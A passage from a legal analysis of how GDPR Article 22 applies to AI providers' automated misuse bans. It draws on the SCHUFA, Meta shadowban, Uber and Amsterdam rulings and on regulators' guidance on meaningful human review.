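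The Wiesbaden court asked about a score that one controller sends to another. A vendor that only runs the provider's conversations through a classifier, on the provider's instructions, is normally a processor. The provider then remains responsible under Article 22 and has to get enough information from the vendor to explain the ban. A vendor that maintains its own database of suspicious email addresses or payment cards, and sells a risk score to many clients, is a controller, as SCHUFA was. If the provider closes accounts whenever the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, the vendor may itself have made an automated decision about the customer, even if the customer has never heard of the vendor.

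Courts differ on how such a person can prove this. A regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presumed that a business which pays for a credit score is strongly influenced by it, unless the contrary is shown. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), is stricter. In its case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice. A lower court thought it was enough that the score was generally a decisive factor for such businesses. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this on 11 June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had taken a concrete decision about the man or what effect it had on him.

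The tester could easily show that a decision was made, since her account is closed. Under the Austrian approach, she would still need evidence that the vendor's score led to the closure. She would not need that evidence under the Bayreuth presumption if a court extended it from credit scores to misuse scores. In either country, she would first have to find out that a vendor was involved.

### Decisions made in several stages

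Even within one company, it can be hard to identify when a person or system makes a decision. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines systems that sort people in several steps, some manual and some automated. It identifies five complications for Article 22, all of which can arise in a provider's process for handling misuse.

A company can use human reviewers in many cases and still leave some people with no human review. Suppose a provider closes 1,000 accounts. Employees examine the 100 cases in which the software was least certain, and the software closes the other 900 on its own. The provider can truthfully say that it combines automated systems with human review. But Article 22 protects each person separately, so reviewing those 100 cases does not count as human review of the other 900. Microsoft documents a process with this structure, in which an AI model reviews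 by default and an employee may step in when confidence is low.

It may also be unclear which step is the decision. In Lyon, it could be the classifier's first label, the account's total passing the threshold, the second model's confirmation or the closure itself. Under SCHUFA, the earlier steps could count, but SCHUFA doesn't settle how to choose among several automated steps that each contribute to the outcome.

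Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect must happen or only be possible. A flag might lead to a ban for one customer and to nothing for another. The Austrian ruling of 2026 requires an actual decision with actual effects, at least before a person can demand an explanation of the logic behind a score. That test works for a customer who has already been banned, but it gives less guidance to a provider that has to know in advance whether the prohibition covers its system.

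Early automated steps can also rule out outcomes before any person gets involved. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary of the tester's conversations might see six requests for exploit code and none of the messages in which she mentioned her client's written permission. Even a diligent reviewer could then have no realistic way of clearing her. In her Jotwell review of the article, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt connects this problem to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

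Finally, focusing on the last step can distract from choices made much earlier. An engineer who lowers the threshold for "cyber abuse" may cause thousands of bans in an afternoon without looking at any individual customer. People wouldn't normally call that a decision about the tester, although it may matter more to her than anything a reviewer does. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret Article 22 in a way that is clear, fair and consistent for many realistic systems. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice has since answered part of their question about where to locate the decision, but that case involved one score and one bank, which is far simpler than a queue with two models and a reviewer.

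### What counts as a serious effect

The GDPR does not define "legal effects" or effects that are "similarly significant". The regulators' 2017 draft guidelines described a legal effect as an impact on someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract, as Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party Publishes Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* reports. CIPL (2017), a data policy think tank with corporate members, accepted that definition but questioned one of the examples, in which a phone company automatically cuts off a customer's service over an unpaid bill. The final guidelines of February 2018, which the EDPB later endorsed, dropped that example and listed the cancellation of a contract instead.

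Read literally, that covers nearly every account ban. Even a customer with a free account has a contract with the AI provider, and a permanent ban ends it. A provider could answer that the contract always allowed it to end the contract over misuse, so the customer has lost nothing they were promised. This assumes the misuse took place, which a wrongly banned customer disputes.

The final guidelines list three factors for judging non-legal effects: whether the decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the impact lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Effects on money, work, education and access to health care weigh heavily.

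The ICO has applied similar criteria to online services in some detail. Its guidance does not bind anyone in the EU, and it is becoming outdated in Britain, where Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. But the ICO wrote its examples for the old British text, which had the same three conditions, and the examples are close to what AI providers do.

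In *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, the ICO describes a social network whose software estimates whether a user is a bot and disables every account above a certain confidence score. The ICO calls this decision solely automated because no person is involved. Whether the ban is also significant enough to fall under Article 22 depends on the service, the user and how that person uses the service. A ban may be significant for some users, such as those who lose money, but not for others. The ICO considers a prompt to reconsider one's behaviour less likely to be significant than a ban or a report to the police.

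The ICO's companion page, *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, gives the example of a video creator whose income comes mainly from a video-sharing service. If software removes one of the creator's videos and this significantly reduces that income, Article 22 applies. The same removal might matter little to someone who posts holiday films. The service in the ICO's example can identify which of its automated decisions have serious effects, but the page doesn't explain how.

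The ICO makes an exception for exact matching. If software removes a link because it is on a list of known child sexual abuse material, the ICO does not consider this a solely automated decision, because people have already judged the material and the software only looks it up. The exception does not cover a classifier that estimates what an unknown image shows, and it probably does not cover software that looks for images similar to known ones. On this view, Article 22 would apply differently to Anthropic's file-hash matches than to the 2,018 reports that began with a classifier.

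That is convincing for removing a file, but less so for closing an account. The people who compiled the list judged an image without knowing anything about the customer. An account may contain a forbidden file because someone stole the password, or because a researcher uploaded a dataset without knowing what was in it. If software closes the account as soon as it finds a match, nobody has considered those possibilities.

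### The politician whose posts stopped travelling

One of the few European judgments to apply Article 22 to sanctions under a platform's own rules comes from Belgium. It concerns Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament since 2019 from the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang. Meta removed several posts from his Facebook page, including images of people in blackface and photographs of a Nazi book burning. In February 2021 it also blocked him from posting and imposed a "shadow ban", a restriction that reduces how many people see a page's posts. Meta says the shadow ban ended late that year.

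A politician sued Meta in Belgium for shadowbanning him. Stolle (2024) recounts in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* that a court in Bruges held that it had no jurisdiction, but the Ghent Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2022 and ordered Meta to suspend any such restriction or pay €1,000 an hour. The Ghent court gave its final judgment on 3 June 2024, and Taimur, van Den Bosch and De Hert (2024) published an English translation in *Shadowbanning Unveiled*.

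Meta told the court that a human reviewer had made the final decision on every sanction. The judges reasoned that Meta should then be able to prove this for each one. It produced such evidence for only one decision, the removal of a book-burning photograph, so the court treated the sanctions as solely automated. Other providers with poor records of who reviewed what could face the same finding.

The court then found that removing posts and attaching warnings to the page had no legal consequences for Vandendriessche and did not significantly affect him, but it gave almost no reasons. It found that the shadow ban did significantly affect him. The average reach of his posts fell by about 95%, from 54,376 people in January 2021 to 2,682 in March, and the court considered Facebook a very important medium for a politician. Like the ICO with its video creator, the judges looked at the measure's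 effect on the particular person.

Article 22 therefore applied to the shadow ban, but the court accepted that Meta could rely on an exception because it needed automated decisions to enforce its contract with users. The court also rejected the argument that Meta had relied on Vandendriessche's political opinions, which would have triggered the stricter rules for special category data. In the judges' view, Meta had acted on breaches of its rules. Meta still lost because it had given Vandendriessche no way to contest the shadow ban and have a person reconsider it. The GDPR requires such safeguards even when the exception applies.

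The court found the post removals unlawful as well, but for a different reason. It held that Meta's privacy notice had to mention every form of automated decision-making, whether or not Article 22 covered it. This is debatable, because the provision the court relied on, Article 13(2)(f), refers to the automated decisions that Article 22 describes. Another court could easily read that provision more narrowly.

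Meta had also breached its duty under Belgian law to perform the contract in good faith. It imposed the shadow ban more than six months after the posts in question, under a system of "strikes" that it did not properly explain, and it kept selling advertisements to Vandendriessche. The court gave the advertising sales great weight because they suggested that Meta preferred sanctions that cost it nothing.

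Vandendriessche had claimed €91,696.20 for advertisements he bought to reach his own followers. The court awarded €26,779.03, plus €500 for damage to his reputation from two unjustified warnings. It did not find enough proof that the shadow ban had continued after 2021. His average reach in 2022 was still only about a quarter of its 2020 level, but Meta had changed its system to show everyone less political and social content, which might explain the difference.

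Meta had blocked Vandendriessche from posting for months, but the court did not assess that sanction because he asked for no compensation for it. This block is the most interesting sanction for AI providers because it resembles an account suspension. The judgment is still useful to a banned customer, because a shadow ban leaves the account open, and if a partial restriction can be significant, a complete ban can be too. According to Pinsent Masons, a Dutch court also relied on Article 22 in a dispute between X and a user named Mekić over a shadow ban.

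### From a refused prompt to a permanent ban

The table applies these criteria to a casual user, who asks a chatbot for recipes and travel tips, and to the tester in Lyon. It assumes that no person had a meaningful part in the sanction. None of the rulings above concerned an AI service, so the entries are predictions.

| Sanction | Serious enough for a casual user? | Serious enough for the Lyon tester? |
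|---|---|---|
| One refused or altered answer | No | Almost certainly not |
| Warning | No | Probably not |
| Stricter filters, or loss of the model's cyber capabilities | No | Possibly, if it stops her paid work |
| Suspension for a week | Probably not | Probably, with a report due in four days |
| Permanent ban | Unsettled | Very probably |
| Entry on a shared ban list, or report to the police | Probably | Very probably |

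Refusing a prompt is arguably a decision, given how broadly the Court of Justice reads that word, but the effect is usually trivial because the customer can rephrase the request or look elsewhere. This could change if each refusal raised the account's misuse score and the score later triggered a ban. The customer could then argue, based on SCHUFA, that the scoring itself falls under Article 22, even though no single refusal does.

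Whether the middle rows fall under Article 22 depends on the customer's work. A casual user may never notice that the model has stopped answering questions about exploits. The tester may be paying mostly for those answers, so losing them could affect her as much as a ban. The Ghent judgment supports her case, because Vandendriessche also kept an account that no longer did what he needed. A week's suspension is harder to classify because the guidelines give weight to lasting effects. A week is short, but she can permanently lose a client if she misses a deadline.

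The provider's best argument on a permanent ban is that the customer can subscribe to a competitor within minutes. This has some force, since a bank's refusal of a loan is harder to work around. But her notes for the job are in the closed account, and a competitor may require its own vetting before it helps with security work. The Ghent court gave little weight to a similar argument. Vandendriessche could still reach his followers by paying for advertisements, but the judges treated the cost as damage that Meta had caused. Uber drivers blocked by the company's software have a stronger case than the customer or Vandendriessche, because they earn their living through the account.

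The authorities conflict most directly over permanent bans of casual users. If cancelling a contract is always a legal effect, as the 2018 guidelines suggest, Article 22 covers the ban however much it affects the user. If the ICO is right that some bans have neither a legal nor a similarly significant effect, the user may have no claim under Article 22. The text supports the guidelines more clearly, because Article 22(1) lists "legal effects" as an alternative to a significant effect. But a judge might hesitate to apply the same prohibition to closing a forgotten free account as to refusing a loan.

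The provider rarely knows how much a customer depends on the account it is about to ban. Analysing how each person uses the service would mean more profiling, and would still miss someone who began relying on the account for work last week. It would be simpler and legally safer to treat every permanent ban of a person in Europe as serious enough to fall under Article 22.

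## What did the Uber cases decide about blocking accounts by software?

In August 2026 the AP, the Dutch regulator, fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts and for telling the drivers too little about it. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also ruled against Uber over closed accounts, although Uber said in that case that its employees had reviewed the evidence. Drivers and AI customers use their accounts for different things, but the enforcement looks similar because in both cases software flags a suspicious pattern and the account stops working.

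### A complaint from France

The regulators' case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned, among other things, the information Uber gave drivers, the transfer of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform.

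The AP led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The CNIL worked with it on the checks, the analysis of the evidence and the draft decision. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 over the transfers.

The security tester in Lyon could also complain to the CNIL, but the drivers waited about six years for a decision on the blocks, and the tester's report is due in four days.

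### What the AP found

Between 2018 and 2022, when the violations took place, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and passenger ratings, and temporarily blocked accounts it flagged for possible fraud. Sterling's August 2026 Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: drivers who appeared to have taken needless detours to inflate the fare, or to have accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Low passenger ratings could also lead to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one.

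The AP concluded that these were automated decisions because, in the CNIL's words, there was a "complete absence of human intervention". They were also serious enough for Article 22 to apply, since a blocked driver could not take rides or earn money through Uber. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing. The AP did not object to the ratings or the blocks themselves.

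The word "first" matters to AI providers because most of them offer an appeal after the ban. An appeal can correct a mistake, but it doesn't change how the company made the original decision. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by a compliance vendor, draws the same distinction.

The second violation the AP found was that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Article 13 of the GDPR lists what a company must tell people when it collects their data, including whether it will make automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. Kaamel, citing the news service MLex, adds that the AP also considered Uber's reasons for blocking accounts not detailed enough for drivers to understand or challenge the decision.

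Article 22 allows some automated decisions, for example when they are necessary for a contract, and the Ghent court accepted that exception for Meta's shadow ban. According to Kaamel, the AP's announcement does not mention whether Uber relied on an exception, and the AP had not published the full decision when Kaamel wrote. If the AP considered the contract exception and rejected it, its reasons could matter more to AI providers than the announcement.

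### How the AP arrived at the amount

The GDPR's 4% cap on fines applies to worldwide turnover in the financial year before the decision. Uber's turnover for 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was roughly €1.78 billion. The actual fine is 1.85% of turnover and about 46% of the maximum. Uber was smaller when the violations ended in 2022, so the long investigation raised the maximum fine.

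The AP followed the European regulators' common guidelines on fines. Under these, a regulator first rates how serious a violation is and chooses a starting amount. This is at most 20% of the legal maximum for a violation of low or medium seriousness, and between 20% and 100% for a very serious one. The regulator then adjusts this amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and checks that the total is proportionate and high enough to deter.

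A total of 46% suggests that the AP considered at least one of the two violations very serious, but its announcement does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the poor information. An AI provider therefore can't tell how large a fine it would face for automated bans if it had informed its customers properly.

### Uber's answer

Uber disputes the decision on the facts and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. In a statement published by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, it said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that it now offers drivers human review and appeals. It also said few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

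The table compares Uber's answer with the AP's findings, as the two regulators and Reuters describe them.

| Reason for the block | Length | The AP's finding | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Automated | Usually brief |
| Suspected fraud | Permanent | No finding reported | A person always reviewed the case |
| Low ratings | Temporary | Automated | No specific answer reported |
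| Low ratings | Permanent | Automated | Never automated |

Uber directly contradicts the AP only on permanent blocks for low ratings. This dispute is factual, and Uber's records should show whether an employee opened each case before Uber closed the account. Meta lost on this point in Ghent because it could prove human review for only one of its sanctions.

Uber has publicly defended its temporary blocks for suspected fraud by pointing to their length, and doesn't claim that a person made the decisions. This argument has some legal weight, because the regulators' guidelines treat the duration of an effect as relevant. A court could hold that losing a month's fares is serious enough for Article 22 to apply but that losing an evening's is not. The AP's finding on these blocks therefore looks fairly secure on the facts, though its legal reasoning is open to challenge.

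The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it helps Uber less than it first appears to. The AP has not published its own count, so nobody outside the case knows how many drivers the violations affected. If the total is small, Uber can fairly argue that the fine is disproportionate, because it would be very large for each driver harmed. The AP can reply that fines are also meant to deter, and that €1 million would not deter a company with Uber's turnover.

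Uber says the conduct has ended, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary dated 8 October 2026, confirms that the company has stopped the violations. It also reports that Uber has appealed and that there is no final court decision.

The appeal could take years and may well change the result. Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or were being challenged. A court in Rome annulled one of them, a €15 million fine against OpenAI, on jurisdictional grounds in 2026. The Uber decision is good evidence of how regulators read Article 22, but no court has yet confirmed it.

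IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), an article from a Dutch technology news site, predicts that the appeal will help settle when a system merely flags cases for a person and when its recommendation is in effect the decision. It may not, because the AP found that nobody took part in the decisions. A court could uphold the fine, or reject the AP's account of the facts, without saying how much human review is enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to deal with that question more directly.

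### The Amsterdam rulings of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers who sued worked in Britain, and the App Drivers & Couriers Union supported them. They sued for information under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

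The court held that this right covers only decisions under Article 22. So before ruling on what the drivers could learn, it had to determine whether software alone had made each decision and how seriously the decision had affected the driver.

One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber had told them they had broken their contracts by committing fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost a significant part of their income.

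Uber argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions to close accounts. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database on platform work, reports that the court found the employees' reviews to be only a symbolic act. The closures therefore counted as automated despite the employees' involvement.

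The regulators' guidelines on Article 22 likewise require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review doesn't count. WageIndicator also notes that there had been no personal contact with the drivers in these cases. This makes it harder to show that a review was real, because an employee who never hears from the driver knows only what the software recorded. For example, a long detour may look like fraud on a map when the driver was avoiding a closed road.

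In 2026, Uber maintains that it never permanently blocked a driver for suspected fraud without human review. But in 2023 the court had already ruled that the review Uber described was not enough for these four drivers. So Article 22 can apply when a company has no human reviewer, as the AP found, or when it cannot show that its reviewers did much.

The other two judgments concerned decisions less drastic than closing an account. According to WageIndicator's summaries of the two cases, drivers in the second Uber case asked about the software that matches them with passengers, the system that sets fares in advance, and how their average ratings were calculated; in the third case, drivers asked Ola about how it allocated rides, an "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score". The court granted most of the drivers' requests but refused one driver's.

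Ola's fraud score is the closest of these to an AI provider's misuse score. Both estimate, from someone's pattern of use, how likely they are to be breaking the rules, and both stay within the company that calculated them. The Ola judgment, which came eight months before the Court of Justice treated a score sold to a bank as a decision in SCHUFA, gives some support to the view that a score can fall under Article 22 without leaving the company. The support is limited because a ride-hailing score can affect what work a driver gets each day, while a misuse score usually has no effect on the customer until it passes a threshold.

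The companies also argued that explaining their algorithms would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that protecting trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, and that the companies could give partial information. They had to disclose the factors the software used and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Eurofound records that the court ruled against Uber again in October 2023.

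Metikoš's 2023 commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") calls the three judgments a partial victory for drivers. Metikoš, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, approved of the court's demand for a real explanation but not of its limiting the right to an explanation to Article 22 cases. The court had relied on the English and French versions of the GDPR, and Metikoš argued that both can equally well be read more broadly. Austria's data protection authority adopted a broader reading in 2020, when it ordered a company to explain a decision that was not fully automated.

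The narrow reading can work badly for banned customers. Suppose an employee of the provider really reviewed the Lyon tester's case but relied heavily on a model's summary. Article 22 might then not apply to the ban, and on the Amsterdam court's reading she would have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the model had assessed her. Someone whose reviewer trusted a faulty summary might have the strongest interest in that information.

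### A stricter rule for platform workers

The EU has since addressed account closures directly in the Platform Work Directive of October 2024, which covers people who work through digital labour platforms such as Uber. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. People who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the competence and authority to override them.

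This rule is simpler and stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR. Drivers don't have to prove that a suspension significantly affected them, so Uber's argument that its fraud suspensions were brief would not help. The rule has no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the worker has agreed to. Self-employed workers have the same protection as employees. Under Article 11, the platform must give its reasons in writing, and if the worker asks for a review, the platform must normally send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks.

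Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late August, IO+ described this as still under way across the EU. Because a directive is addressed to governments, a driver in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce it against a private company in court. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take the government to court. Drivers can still rely on Article 22, which applies directly in every member state.

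The directive applies to platforms that organise paid work by individuals, so it can cover someone who labels training data through a gig-work app, but not a customer who pays to use the finished model. An AI provider could still adopt the directive's rule voluntarily. The directive supports both sides of the argument about Article 22. It shows that EU lawmakers consider human decisions on account closures workable for some very large platforms. It also shows that they can require a human decision in every case, and they have not done so for customers of online services.

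### Drivers, developers and casual users

The main difference between a driver and an AI customer is that the driver earns money through the account, while the customer usually pays for it. Uber brings a driver passengers and pays the fares, so a driver who loses the account loses that income. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes loses a convenience and perhaps some saved conversations. The Uber decision does little to show that a ban of this kind is serious enough for Article 22.

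Developers can be much closer to drivers. A sole trader in Porto might sell a menu-translation app that gets every translation from one provider's model. If the provider's software cuts off his access, the app stops working for all his users, and some of them will cancel. He is better off than a driver in that he may be able to connect the app to a competing model within days. But users who leave may not return, whereas a driver whose account reopens can pick up the next passenger.

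The GDPR protects sole traders but not companies, so the developer's position would be weaker if he had opened the account in the name of a limited company. He would then have to argue that the ban was also a decision about him personally.

The Uber case slightly weakens the argument that a banned customer can go to a competitor. According to summaries of the decision by the European Data Protection Board and the CNIL, the AP relied on the drivers' loss of income from Uber. Neither summary mentions whether the drivers could have worked for someone else. If a court took the same approach to AI services, the developer would have to prove only what he lost while blocked. The provider could still argue that a competing model is easier to find than other work.

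The AP treated Uber's temporary fraud blocks as decisions in their own right. This finding may also apply to AI providers, which suspend accounts while they look into a suspicion. OpenAI, for example, temporarily cuts off some business customers when suspicious activity passes a threshold. On the AP's view, a person who works through an AI service can challenge the first automatic suspension, even if the provider regards it as a precaution and an employee later reviews the case and reopens the account.

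Dutch courts may soon consider measures that fall short of a block. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who founded the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io, told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for Uber drivers. In a separate collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (de Rechtspraak), a foundation claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets pay and allocates rides for drivers who still have their accounts. If the foundation wins, an AI customer who earns a living through a service could more plausibly challenge an automatic restriction, such as losing access to a model's cybersecurity capabilities, without waiting for a ban.

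## What makes human involvement meaningful?

Uber employees had some part in the account closures that the Amsterdam court examined in 2023, but the court considered their reviews symbolic. The GDPR doesn't specify what or how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Regulators have issued non-binding guidance on this, which is the best indication of what a supervisory authority would ask an AI provider to show.

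### The test in the regulators' guidance

Under the EU regulators' 2018 guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

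*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), lists questions for organisations that design a review process. The AP published the final version on 23 July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that it requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, concentrates on whether oversight works and offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS followed it with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The British ICO's draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), interprets the new British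 law, which defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

| What the reviewer needs | 2018 EU guidelines | AP draft | EDPS | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can change it, and feels free to | Can override it without fear of consequences | Has discretion and authority to alter it |
| Material | All relevant data | All relevant data, including facts the software lacked | Information needed to evaluate the output | Data and factors behind the decision |
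| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Knows the subject and broadly how the software works | Trained, and expert where the subject requires it | Trained in the system's logic, limits and risks |
| Time | Not mentioned | Enough for the case, with no fixed minimum | Enough, with a maximum workload per shift | Not listed separately |

The AP and the EDPS both consider formal authority to override a system insufficient for meaningful human involvement. Both cite Poland's public employment service, which used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override the result but rarely did. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An AI provider would create the same problem if its reviewers could approve a ban with one click but had to justify to a manager every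 decision not to ban a user.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the software. In the Lyon tester's case, the reviewer would have to know that programs that prove a weakness are normal in security testing, and that cyber classifiers tend to flag people who write them. The AP accepts that one person may not know both fields well enough, and suggests a team that pairs a subject specialist with someone who understands the algorithm.

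The regulators differ most on how far the reviewer has to look beyond the software's own data. The AP wants reviewers to be able to add facts, and sometimes to contact the person concerned. If reviewers have no room for such judgments, the AP considers that the decision could still count as solely automated. The ICO more narrowly asks reviewers to consider the data and factors behind the decision. The tester's contract with the online shop isn't in her conversations, so a reviewer could satisfy the ICO's wording without learning that the contract exists.

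The EDPS also wants reviewers to be motivated to reduce the risk to the people affected. It blames performance targets for the failure of Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme in which employees processed automated debt notices without proper review. In its checklist, the EDPS goes further than the other guidance and suggests that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so a private company that used a single reviewer would not break the law merely by departing from it.

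Failing the test also has milder consequences in Britain. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change that took effect on 5 February 2026 as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British company whose human review turns out to be a formality can often keep the automated decision if it provides the safeguards, whereas in the EU it would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22.

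### A review before the ban and a review after it

In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention". Human involvement is what a person does before a decision takes effect, and it determines whether the decision is solely automated. Human intervention is a review that the customer can request after a solely automated decision. In the EU, the AP uses "human intervention" for both, while Article 22(3) of the GDPR uses it for the later review.

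An automated ban still falls under Article 22 if staff review it only on appeal, however good that review is. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement there. The same applies to an AI provider whose employees review bans only on appeal. The provider must still offer that review if it justifies its automated bans by contract or explicit consent, because Article 22(3) then entitles the customer to human intervention.

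Some providers may prefer to let software suspend the account and have an employee decide whether to make the ban permanent. The suspension is still automated, like Uber's temporary blocks, and whether it is serious enough for Article 22 depends partly on how long the review takes. A suspension of one night probably isn't, but one that lasts three of the four days before the tester's deadline might be. The provider therefore has a legal reason to review suspensions quickly.

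Flagging an account for review is legally safer than suspending it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) advised the Dutch government on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. According to a government answer summarising the advice, published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the tax authorities need no specific law for such selection if they use it only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.

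The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) attached conditions to this. According to its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter about the Dutch tax administration, they include examining and countering the risk of discrimination beforehand and checking for it periodically. By analogy, an AI provider may let a classifier fill the review queue, but it should test whether the classifier flags people who write in certain languages too often.

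The letter also cites guidance on meaningful intervention from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several consultation respondents asked about the guidance's legal status. The AP calls the guidance a tool and not a checklist, but a provider under investigation in the Netherlands should expect the AP to use it.

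### Scores, samples and thresholds

The provider in Lyon could involve its employees in permanent bans in several ways, and the cheap ones fail the test.

In the simplest arrangement, an employee sees "cyber abuse, 0.94" beside the tester's account number and clicks to approve or reject the ban. The decision is almost certainly still solely automated, because even an employee with full authority to reject the ban has no basis for doing so. The AP gives the similar example of a risk score of 0.5 and observes that without context nobody can tell what produced the score or how it compares with others. A list of the factors that raised the score would help the employee understand the software but would reveal little about the tester. The provider would have a better argument if the score came with a link to the conversations and employees regularly opened it.

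Employees could instead examine one case in a hundred thoroughly. The other 99 bans would remain solely automated, which is why the ICO considers ad hoc spot-checking insufficient. If an employee examines a sampled case before the ban takes effect and can stop the ban, that ban probably passes the test.

Sampling is still useful for quality control. If the employees examine 100 of 10,000 bans and find three wrong ones, the provider can estimate that roughly 300 were wrong in total, though it won't know which the other 297 are. The EDPS accepts that organisations that make very many decisions may have to rely on samples, and recommends checking high-risk cases and those where the system has low confidence more often. A provider that relies on samples needs an Article 22 exception for every serious ban that nobody reviewed.

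The person who sets the threshold, say at 0.9, but sees no cases contributes even less to any particular ban. The ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because that work happens long before anyone is affected. The provider's best reply comes from the same draft, where the ICO accepts that software makes no decision when it only applies a simple rule a person has already set. The ICO's example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards it accepts.

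"Close every account above 0.9" isn't really such a rule, because the score is itself an evaluation of the tester that no person made. The argument works better for a rule that refuses any account with a billing address in a country the provider doesn't serve. Even then, a provider in the EU can't count on the British exception, because the Court of Justice reads the word "decision" broadly.

### Reading the flagged conversation

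A review will probably count as meaningful human involvement if an employee reads the flagged conversations before the customer is banned, has enough time to do so, understands security work and can clear the customer. The ICO gives a comparable example in which a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a personnel manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

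Poor working conditions can make human review a formality. The AP cites research on people who moderated content for a large social network after an algorithm had flagged it. They had low pay, few relevant qualifications and often only a few seconds for each item, and the researcher found it hard to call them decision makers. People who review AI conversations can need much more time, because a conversation full of code takes far longer to judge than a photograph.

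What the employee sees first can also influence the outcome. If the screen shows "cyber abuse" in red above the conversation, the employee may presume guilt before reading it. The AP warns that red risk scores and labels such as "potential fraudster" can imply guilt. It suggests having reviewers make some decisions before seeing the algorithm's output, and adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. A provider could hide the label until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion, and could mix some unflagged accounts into the queue so that reviewers don't assume everyone in it is guilty.

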